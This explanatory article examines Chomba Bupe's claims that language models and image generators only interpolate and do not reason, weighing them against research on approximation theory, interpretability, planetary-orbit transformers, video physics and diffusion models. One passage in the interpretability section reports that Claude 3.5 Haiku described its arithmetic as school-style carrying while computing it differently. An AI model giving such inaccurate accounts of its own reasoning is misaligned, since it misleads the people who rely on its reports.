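# Chomba Bupe's skepticism of claims about language-model reasoning and artificial general intelligence

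## Who Chomba Bupe is, and the early writing on the limits of deep learning

Chomba Bupe is a machine-learning developer, reportedly from Zambia, who posts on X as @ChombaBupe and earlier answered questions on Quora. Bupe is best known for criticizing the idea that today's artificial intelligence reasons. The criticism is mostly of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Bupe describes both LLMs and image generators as curves fitted to their training data. In Bupe's view, they handle new inputs by filling gaps between the examples in that data, which is not reasoning. Bupe also doubts forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

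Only an outline of Bupe's working life is on record. Bupe's X profile reads "Tech entrepreneur | machine intelligence", and a thread of 1 January 2025 describes an engineering background and a hands-on route into machine learning. In *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning*, a Quora answer that the website Data Science Central reprinted, Bupe recalls setting out to build a machine that "sees", discovering how hard vision is, and narrowing the project until it was possible to finish. Bupe describes the result modestly, as covering "a small niche area" of vision.

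Bupe's arguments survive mostly as short posts. Thread Reader, a service that joins the posts of an X thread into a single page, shows the opening posts of about twenty Bupe threads from February 2024 to January 2026. The Quora answer is older and somewhat longer. Bupe has no known research paper on these claims, which makes them harder to test. Readers expect a paper to include definitions and evidence, but an opening post tends to give the thesis, and any support from later in the thread may be missing. Readers therefore have to consider more than one meaning of words like "solved" and "interpolate" before they can fairly call Bupe right or wrong.

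### What it means to fit a curve

The description of a neural network as a fitted curve is literally correct. A very small example shows why, and also where the argument is incomplete.

Suppose someone drops a stone from a tower and measures how far it has fallen after 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The answers are 4.9, 11.0 and 19.6 metres. Now draw a straight line through (or near) those three points on a graph, so as to predict the distance $y$ from the time $t$:

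$$y = wt + b$$

The line has two adjustable numbers, $w$ and $b$, which are its parameters. To choose them one needs a measure of how wrong the line is, and the usual choice is to square the error at each point and add up the squares:

$$L(w,b) = \sum_i (wt_i + b - y_i)^2$$

At first, $w$ and $b$ are both zero, so the line predicts that the stone never moves, and $L$ is about 530. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change in the two numbers lowers $L$ fastest. One step in that direction (0.05 times the gradient) takes $w$ to about 6.1 and $b$ to about 3.6, and $L$ drops to about 40. After many more steps, the numbers settle at $w = 14.7$ and $b = -10.2$, where $L$ is about 1, the lowest value possible for a straight line.

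That is training, and the procedure is called gradient descent. Adjusting a formula's parameters until its outputs match known examples is known more generally as function approximation. Neil Lawrence's *Real World Machine Learning Challenges* describes the same method in technical terms. It combines data and a model through a prediction function (here the line) and an objective function (here $L$) to produce a learning algorithm. Lawrence adds that if either function is too complex, it can be hard to find an algorithm that works.

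A neural network replaces the straight line with a far more flexible formula made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result on. The weights are the parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Its input is text turned into numbers, and its output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The error is small when the actual next piece had a high probability. Otherwise, the procedure is the same as in the stone example.

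The fitted line can also estimate distances at times nobody measured. At 1.75 seconds it gives 15.5 metres, close to the true figure of 15.0. This is interpolation, estimating a value between known examples. Estimating outside the range of the examples is called extrapolation, and here the line is much less accurate. At 5 seconds it gives 63 metres, about half the 122 metres the stone has fallen (ignoring air resistance), and at time zero it places the stone ten metres above the point of release.

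A fitted curve can extrapolate correctly if its formula has the same shape as the process behind the data. Fitting $y = at^2$ to the same three points, with the same training method, gives $a = 4.9$, which is correct at 5 seconds and for as long as the stone keeps falling freely. But the points alone don't show which shape is right, since infinitely many curves pass through any three points and can differ wildly elsewhere. Mathematicians showed in the late 1980s that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function over a bounded range. Their theorem doesn't cover inputs outside that range, or whether training will find the right weights.

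So "it is only function approximation" does not by itself imply "it fails on anything new". That conclusion also needs an empirical premise about what kinds of function networks learn in training. The meaning of "between" is also much less clear for the thousands of numbers that encode a picture or a page of text than for a single input such as time, where anyone can see which times lie between the measurements. A good part of the dispute over Bupe's main argument is about what "between" means for these larger inputs.

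The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already drawn the same distinction in *Deep Learning* (2018), an appraisal of the many-layered networks that had come to dominate the field. Marcus focused more on the conditions under which networks succeed than on what is impossible for them. Marcus argued that networks generalize well when there is a great deal of data and the test cases resemble the training cases, so that new answers fall between old ones. Speech recognition suited them because it sorts recordings into a limited and stable set of sounds. Marcus denied that the same approach was a general solution to artificial intelligence, because with finite data a system keeps meeting things unlike its examples. Bupe's later posts belong to this line of criticism, though the conclusion about reasoning is Bupe's own.

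### The Quora answer

The reprint of Bupe's answer is undated. Data Science Central lists it near a post about a recently finished contest on detecting insincere Quora questions. That contest ended in early 2019, so the reprint probably dates from about then, though this is weak evidence. The answer itself may be older, but it can't be much older than 2015, because Bupe mentions algorithms beating humans on ImageNet.

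Quora was then a plausible place for such a discussion. *Top 10 Quora Machine Learning Writers and Their Best Advice* (Mayo, 2015) put Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, at the top of its list, with 68,379 views. Anyone else could answer questions there too.

Bupe begins by saying that no machine-learning problem, recent or old, has been solved as far as Bupe is aware. Bupe writes that researchers take on easier problems in the hope that the answers will add up to solutions of the harder ones, although press coverage gives the impression that they are rapidly solving the field's problems with deep learning. Bupe regards this approach as the way research normally works and uses the story of the vision project as an example. The answer is milder than Bupe's later threads and leaves open the possibility that the small problems will add up.

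Games are Bupe's main example. DeepMind, the London laboratory, had announced that it wanted to "solve intelligence" and was focusing on programs that play games. Bupe defends this approach because games are complicated enough to be interesting, yet have simple rules and reward the player for learning them. Games also run much faster than real life, so a program on powerful hardware can collect years of playing experience in a day.

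This part of Bupe's answer, his defence of games, has aged well. In October 2019 Data Science Weekly's *Issue 308* (2019) included OpenAI's summary of a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI had trained the hand's two neural networks entirely in simulation, with the same reinforcement-learning code (learning by trial, error and reward) that it had used for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. It added a new method that automatically varied the simulated conditions more and more widely during training. Tools built for a game were therefore useful for a physical problem. The networks tracked and turned the cube, but a conventional algorithm worked out which turns to make, so the word "solve" needs some care.

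The hand's behavior is also hard to classify as either interpolation or extrapolation. It kept working when someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe, which had never happened in training. That fits the description of extrapolation, but it also fits interpolation, because the simulation had included so many strange physical conditions that a nudge from a stuffed giraffe fell somewhere among them.

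Bupe's other example is object detection, the task of finding the objects in a picture. Bupe points out that most of this work amounts to drawing flat boxes round objects, whereas real objects have positions and orientations in three dimensions, and that getting from one to the other is not trivial. A flat box takes four numbers, two for its position and two for its size. A box that can turn freely in space takes nine, with three each for position, size and rotation. A single picture does not determine these numbers. The height of an object in an image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a car 1.5 metres tall at 15 metres and a van 3 metres tall at 30 metres look equally tall. To tell them apart, a system has to know how big cars and vans usually are or get the distance from another source. Bupe was right about the difficulty, but engineers have since reduced it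 enough to make three-dimensional detection a working part of driverless taxis, largely by adding laser ranging and extra cameras, which supply the distance.

### What counts as solved

Bupe says that no problem counts as solved but later in the same answer calls two problems solved, which is a contradiction if taken literally. The two are MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, whose best-known contest required programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

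Bupe clearly has in mind a distinction between a dataset and the task it stands for. Bupe calls MNIST a toy next to the real variety of handwritten digits, and ImageNet easier than what human vision copes with every day. A program has solved a dataset when it makes about as few errors on the held-back test images as the labels allow, and it has solved the task when it does comparably well on whatever images people need it to read. Every MNIST digit is scaled to a standard size and centred in the frame, so a network can be nearly perfect on those images and still do badly with a digit that sits in a corner or on a crumpled receipt.

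The comparison with humans on ImageNet was rather narrow. The human error rate that networks beat in 2015, about 5%, came mainly from one person who had practised on the categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Better evidence for Bupe's distinction came in 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a big drop for images that were supposed to be of the same kind. But the networks that had done best on the old images also did best on the new ones, so years of work on the dataset had produced real progress on the task, though less than the headline scores indicated.

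Bupe's opening claim that nothing had been solved is right if "solved" means that a system never does worse than a person under any conditions, but hardly anything in engineering meets that standard, so the claim tells us little. A more useful test is whether a field has gone from having no working system to having practical ones. The essay *Four of Mitchell's open problems are closed* (2025) applies roughly this test to nine open questions that the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell listed in 2006. It counts four as solved: whether unlabelled data can help supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answers), how to transfer what a system learns on one task to related tasks, how far data mining is compatible with privacy, and whether computer perception would merge with machine learning. For the first of these, the essay cites work from 2013, 2018 and 2019,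 so researchers were making progress on it at about the time Data Science Central reprinted Bupe's answer. By this test, Bupe's claim was already doubtful when it appeared and is false now. The essay counts the other five questions as still open, including whether anyone can build a system that never stops learning. That gives some support to Bupe's more modest point that researchers had begun with the easier problems.

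In another Quora answer, *The Most Unresolved Problem In Machine Learning*, Kevin Murphy, a research scientist at Google, chose unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. Murphy was most unsure what goal such a system should have. Making the observed data as probable as possible seemed to Murphy the wrong goal, even if the data lay in the future, such as when a program must predict every pixel of a video's coming frames. Murphy may still be right about pixels, but developers used almost exactly this goal for text. They trained networks to make the next piece of text as probable as possible, which produced the language models that Bupe's later threads are about.

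## The claim that language models interpolate and do not reason

Bupe's threads on language models take a harder line than the Quora answer did. In posts from April 2024 to January 2026, Bupe argues that these models only interpolate and that interpolating is not reasoning. The argument comes in pieces across several threads. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A language model is a function that developers have fitted to data.
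2. Infinitely many functions fit the same data, so the model fills the gaps between examples by assuming that the function is smooth.
3. Nothing guarantees that the fit holds outside the region the data came from.
4. Filling gaps is not intelligence.

The first three steps are roughly true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The fourth step combines a claim about what models can do with a decision about which things to call intelligent. Most of the objections come from researchers who were writing about neural networks in general rather than replying to Bupe.

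### A fitted function that runs many times

The first step is literally true, but one run of the function only gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function on the result. Answering a hard question may take many thousands of runs, and each run can use the tokens added after earlier ones.

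Some sceptics argue from the limits of a single run. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This is a fair point about one run, since some problems need more steps than a network has layers. The argument is much weaker against a model that writes out its intermediate steps, just as most people can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

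Bupe also has a thread explaining the phrase "stochastic parrot" in terms of sampling, the random draw by which a program picks each token. Emily Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase in 2021, objected instead that a language model produces text without any reference to meaning. In a passage quoted in the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, they call it "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Randomness is incidental, because a program can take the most probable token every time and still produce sensible text. The essay treats the criticism as refuted on some readings and valid on others, and adds that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now applies the label only to language models as such and exempts "AI systems".

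### Why interpolation needs assumptions too

Take three data points: (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The obvious function through them is $f(x) = x$. But this one passes through them as well, whatever the value of $c$, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2:

$$g(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

At $x = 3$, outside the data, $f$ gives 3 and $g$ gives $3 + 6c$. The functions also disagree between the data points. At $x = 1.5$, $f$ gives 1.5 and $g$ gives $1.5 - 0.375c$, which is 0 when $c = 4$.

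Bupe is therefore right that data alone don't fill the gaps. However, this applies to both interpolation and extrapolation, and to people as well as networks. A physicist who prefers $f$ has the same three points and also relies on an assumption, that simple laws are more likely. One learner is better than another because of which functions it favours.

Smoothness is also a rather poor description of the functions language models tend to learn. Adding the word "not" to a contract changes one token among thousands and can reverse the meaning, so a function whose output always changed only slightly after a small edit would be useless. A defender of Bupe could answer that the function is smooth in the network's internal representation, where the two contracts may lie far apart. That may well be true, but then building the representation is most of what the network does, and Bupe's phrase doesn't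 describe it.

### What the approximation theorem covers

For the claim about the sampled region, Bupe relies on the late-1980s theorem about networks and continuous functions, known as the universal approximation theorem. Its usual form is about networks with a single hidden layer:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $k$ is the number of units, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear rule each unit applies, and the other letters are adjustable weights. Let $g$ be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region $K$, and let $\varepsilon$ be any error above zero. If $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial, then some choice of $k$ and the weights makes $|N(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ everywhere in $K$. George Cybenko proved a version for S-shaped rules in 1989, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved the version for non-polynomial rules in 1993.

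Bupe explains the theorem with a proof that treats the network as a lookup table. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a rigorous version for inputs between 0 and 1. If $g$ never changes by more than $M$ per unit of input, the proof divides the interval into pieces of width $\varepsilon/M$. Within each piece $g$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so a table with one entry per piece is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Each entry takes one network unit, which switches on at the start of its piece and adds the difference from the previous entry. For $g(x) = x$ and an error of 0.01, the network needs 100 units.

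This network does fail outside its interval. Its last unit switches on at 0.99, so at $x = 5$ the output is still 0.99. But a mathematician built it by hand for the proof, and training need not produce anything like it. With the common rule $\sigma$ that turns negative totals into zero, two units can compute $g(x) = x$ exactly for every $x$, as $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$.

Bupe also quotes Wikipedia's article on the theorem, but the quotation leaves out the words "the proofs do not apply outside of the region", which appear in a copy of the article on WordDisk. Those words are accurate. The article then asserts that the functions themselves do not extrapolate, which does not follow, because the lack of a guarantee outside the region does not prove that the functions fail there.

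A further problem is that the theorem's region $K$ isn't tied to the training data and can be any closed and bounded region. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so $K can include all of them, even texts that nobody has written. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) extends the theorem to unbounded inputs, for functions that shrink towards zero far from the origin. So a network that is right everywhere may exist. The theorem doesn't show that training will find it, but it doesn't show that inside the sampled region either.

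### Is a language model a lookup table?

The comparison fails if taken literally, because a table would have no entry for most of what people type. A text of 20 tokens is only about a sentence long, but with 50,000 possible tokens in each position, there are about $10^{94}$ such texts, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Most of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to store.

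*Against LLM Reductionism* points out that people mean different things when they call a model "just" a look-up table. Bupe may only mean a table with some smoothing between the entries.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic, produces answers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognizable meaning, traced how these led to an answer, and checked the result by altering the features and observing the effects. For 36 + 59, they found one pathway that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that looks up the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Combined, these give 95.

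The network does contain a lookup table, but it is small and the network uses it in many different contexts. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model had to predict the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it had to work out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Sceptics can also find some support in the model's account of its own arithmetic. When the team asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, but it had not used that method internally.

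In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found a "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin, and when they swapped in features for California, the answer became Sacramento. A table that stored the whole question with its answer would have no middle step to change. But the model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the team's methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments show that the model sometimes computes an answer in several steps, but not how often it does so.

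Attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, is another kind of lookup, and Bupe argues that it weakens as the input grows. Each token gets a score $s$ and a share of the weight proportional to $e^s$. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 18% among 100,000, because the others' tiny shares add up. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this happens in any standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, if the input is long enough. They also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384. In a full-sized model, how long the input must be before attention weakens depends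 on the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In Google's Gemma 7B, that gap averaged 5.8 but reached 32.7, which is enough for one token to keep 99% of the weight among a trillion. Bupe is therefore right that attention has a weakness with long inputs, but the weakness varies a great deal within a single model and is little evidence about how models handle short problems.

### What counts as interpolation

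In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), published three years before Bupe's threads, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun tested the idea that networks work by interpolating. They counted a new example as interpolation if it fell inside the convex hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it fell outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the triangle they form.

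New examples often fall inside the hull of the training examples when there is a single input, such as time, but almost never when there are many. For points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, when $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. At $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion points. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. In real image collections, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell towards zero as the team took more pixels into account. By this definition, an image classifier that does well on new pictures is extrapolating nearly all the time, so it's false that networks fail whenever they extrapolate.

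Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this is the wrong space to look at. A point halfway along a curve is between the curve's ends, but not on the straight line that joins them. To find the equivalent of the curve, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to 8 or even 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images did lie inside the hull. But being inside it made little difference to whether the network was right. Closeness to training examples was a better predictor, especially in the better networks.

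This is some of the best evidence for Bupe's picture, although it comes from small networks that classify digits and small photographs. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can create interpolation that wasn't there before. Every corner of a cube lies outside the convex hull of the other corners, even in higher dimensions, but popular methods for reducing such shapes to two dimensions put some corners in the middle of the others.

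"Interpolation" can therefore mean very different things. If it means averaging training examples, language models do much more than that. If it means staying close to training examples in a space the network has learned, they may never do anything else, but then it is not obvious that reasoning is different. A student who solves a new integral by combining two textbook techniques is also working between known examples.

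### The rabbit experiment

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model writes one token at a time, one might expect it to start the line and only look for a rhyme at the end. Instead the team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. (They were a little generous. One of the successes they print ends in "hare".)

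Bupe argues that the network works as an encoder and decoder, turning the first line into an internal state and then turning that state into a second line. That description is reasonable, but it conflicts with planning only if the state just records the first line. The injections are evidence against that. After a line about moonlight, injecting "green" made the model write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The injected state represented a word the model had not yet written, and it influenced the words leading up to that word.

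It's less clear how widespread this planning is. Lindsey's team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models, adding one set of numbers to the model's internal state at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already favored that rhyme.

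In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui got results closer to Bupe's account. They replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, even where a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from that state. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, much as a decoder refers back to its encoded input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also reports mixed results. Changing the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models changed the rhyme, but once the intervention stopped, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, despite the new words already in the middle of the line.

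The experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token can compute things about more than the next token, although planning a rhyme is far from reasoning in general.

### New problems

Two papers from 2025 support Bupe on novelty. One of them, *OMEGA*, tests models on three kinds of new math problems: harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine separately learned skills, and problems that require a different approach, such as working backwards instead of listing cases. Extra training helped models with the harder versions, much less with combining skills, and hardly at all with changing their approach.

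Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on puzzles about shifting and rearranging letters. The models wrote out their steps and did well on puzzles like those in training, but failed when the combination of operations, the length or the format changed. The experiment is clean because the team knew exactly what was in the training data. But the models were tiny and trained only on these puzzles, so they had little to generalize from.

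The evidence from late 2026 is much stronger, and it counts against the claim. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, for a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version of the proof that a computer had checked line by line.

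Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions from their training data. Their results also sometimes contradicted what experts believed. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explained that month that many researchers had expected it to be 2.

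Bupe wrote the last of these threads in January 2026, before any of this happened. Many of the proofs probably do interpolate, in the sense that they combine known techniques in new ways, but so do most human proofs, and mathematicians call that reasoning. Anyone who denies that the models reason now needs an argument about how they arrive at a proof, because the proofs themselves are correct. The model's failure to make progress on roughly 3,600 problems is weak evidence that it doesn't reason, since people hadn't solved those either.

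## Image and video generators: physics, blending and copyright

Bupe was concerned that videos from Sora, a video generator that OpenAI announced on 15 February 2024, could look convincing and still break the laws of physics. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". In threads of 16 and 18 February, Bupe replied that predicting data is not the same as recovering the process behind it. Bupe compared this to astronomy, where a function fitted to planetary data can predict where the planets will be without containing general relativity.

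That is true, but general relativity is a demanding test. Newton's theory of gravity doesn't contain it either, and leaves 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century of Mercury's motion unexplained, yet nobody calls it a mere curve fit. A more useful test is whether a network learns a rule that works as a law, giving the right answer even in situations unlike its training data.

The first version of Sora often got the physics wrong. OpenAI admitted that it didn't model breaking glass accurately, and that food didn't always change when someone ate it. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, Marcus pointed to a man who disappears when he walks behind another man, and to wolf pups that appear and disappear. He thought more data wouldn't help, because the glitches came from the way the system reconstructs a scene, not from the data. In a second essay, *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*,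 he called Sora a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks but no guide to how it works. That is close to Bupe's view. But bad videos alone can't show whether Sora has learned any physics, since a network may have learned a regularity and still apply it unreliably.

### The orbit study

Bupe returned to the subject on 12 July 2025 in a post with a link whose destination is uncertain. The most likely candidate is a study of planetary orbits that the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa had announced on X the day before, because the study tests almost exactly Bupe's example.

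Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The team then trained the same network a little further, to give the gravitational force on each planet:

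$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to predict the rest. But its force predictions were poor even for our own solar system, where the team had supplied 1% of the true values. The team also took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit them. The program found a different formula for each sample. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

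The comparison was a little unfair because the transformer had only positions to work from. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the transformer had little chance of getting the size of the force right across thousands of systems. This objection is weaker for our own solar system, which has the same few planets throughout.

In the thread announcing the study, Vafa (2025) adds a test of three general-purpose models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were given some of the forces, without being told what the numbers represented, and failed to predict the rest. Newton's laws were certainly in their training data, so the test measures whether a model applies a law unprompted, not whether it has learned the law.

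Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the design of the network. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training nothing told the network which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, with some noise added in training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two, if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

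$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{previous}} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a$$

The acceleration $\vec a$ depends only on the planet's current position relative to the sun. When the network could use only two positions, the team could read the force from its internal activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the team could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. This second network had learned something like Kepler's geometry instead of Newton's forces, and it made better long-range predictions. The task was easier than Vafa's because the sun's pull was the same in every example. Even so, the result suggests that Bupe's claim is too general. A network trained on prediction can learn the force behind an orbit, although accurate predictions don't prove that it has.

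### Physical laws in newer video models

The early experiments on video mostly supported Bupe's view. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) used a simple two-dimensional simulator to compare situations like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and situations outside the training range. According to The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds*, the models relied on surface patterns and didn't learn universal rules. *PISA Experiments* found that leading video generators struggled even with falling objects, but that further training on a fairly small number of simulated videos helped.

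More recent work gives a much better idea of what such training can achieve. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. They used the usual training error for video, with no term for obeying the laws of motion. Before this training, none of the generators could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, all six made the lamp swing most when the shaking was close to the lamp's natural frequency, as a real lamp would.

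Five of the six also got a much subtler effect right. A pendulum takes slightly longer over each swing when the swings are wide. If it starts at an angle of $\theta_0$ radians, and $T_n$ is its period for very small swings, the period is

$$T \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

The true period grows by 7.1% between 10 and 60 degrees. This effect made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a network could have ignored it with little added error. The team also changed the shaking halfway through, in ways unlike any training record. The best model, Wan, followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately.

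When Li's team gave a model called Hunyuan a single picture of a lamp held out at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed at that angle in the generated video instead of swinging. Given two seconds of earlier motion, Hunyuan made the lamp swing correctly. Wan was the only model that managed this from a single picture, and it did so in three of four runs. All six models needed the extra training on lamps, so we can't tell from the experiment how much physics they had learned from ordinary video.

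Another argument is that watching video can never be enough to learn physics. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2026) argues that a child can push a toy and see what happens, but a video model learns only from recordings, so it can't easily tell causes from correlations. The lamp experiment partly avoids this problem because the shaking of the ceiling doesn't depend on the lamp. Each training video therefore works rather like an experiment in which someone pushes the toy.

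Two other groups looked for physics inside video models. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, fed simulated videos into three models and tried to predict physical quantities from the internal activity with a simple linear formula. This method recovered the strength of gravity accurately from the activity but not from the models' input, even when the input had no noise. They could also change the direction an object rolled by altering the activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video models indicate whether an event is physically plausible, even when the videos they produce break physical laws.

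The videos themselves are still unreliable. The best video model averaged 0.473 on *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning. So Bupe was right not to infer physical understanding from Sora's realism. But the stronger claim, that predicting video can't teach a network physical laws, no longer looks defensible.

### Do diffusion models only blend pixels?

Sora and most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Bupe argues in a thread of 31 May 2025 that these models only blend pixels.

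To train a diffusion model, developers take an image, add a random amount of noise and have the network predict the noise. As Chan explains in *Diffusion Models*, they then use gradient descent to reduce the squared error, much as in the example of the falling stone. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats. A text prompt is an extra input that steers each estimate.

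There is some real blending in this. Heitz, Belcour and Chambon (2023), in *Iterative α-(de)Blending*, derive a nearly equivalent model by mixing images with noise and training a network to undo the mixture. But they blend each image with noise, whereas Bupe means that the model blends images with each other. Bupe's formula is

$$S_3 = S_1 M_1 + S_2 M_2$$

Presumably, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are existing images, $S_3$ is the new one, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are masks that set how much each source contributes to each pixel. Suppose $S_1$ is entirely black (0 everywhere) and $S_2$ is entirely white (1 everywhere). Then $S_3 = M_2$, so the right mask can produce any black-and-white picture, including a portrait of someone who doesn't exist. The formula is correct here, but the picture came from the mask. The formula therefore explains very little about where new images come from without an account of how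 the network computes the masks.

Bupe's idea also has a problem with perfect networks. For a finite set of training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, mathematicians can write down the denoiser with the lowest possible error. If $x$ is the noisy image and $\sigma$ is the noise level, its best guess at the clean image is

$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

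This is a weighted average of whole training images, as Bupe describes, but the blending disappears as the noise does. Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1). The formula becomes $D(x) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy pixel of 0.5, the best guess is 0.12 when $\sigma = 2$, which is a nearly even blend, 0.96 when $\sigma = 0.5$, and practically 1 when $\sigma = 0.2$. The program ends up with a copy of the white image. A perfect denoiser would only reproduce its training images, so anything new that a real network produces must come from its deviations from this formula.

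Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, identified these shortcomings in convolutional networks, which estimate each pixel from the patch around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. The best denoiser under these two restrictions compares each noisy patch with patches from all the training images and pulls it towards the ones that match. Neighbouring parts of a new picture can therefore come from different training images. If a picture had ten regions and each could come from any of 1,000 images, there would be $10^{30}$ combinations, though most wouldn't fit together at the edges.

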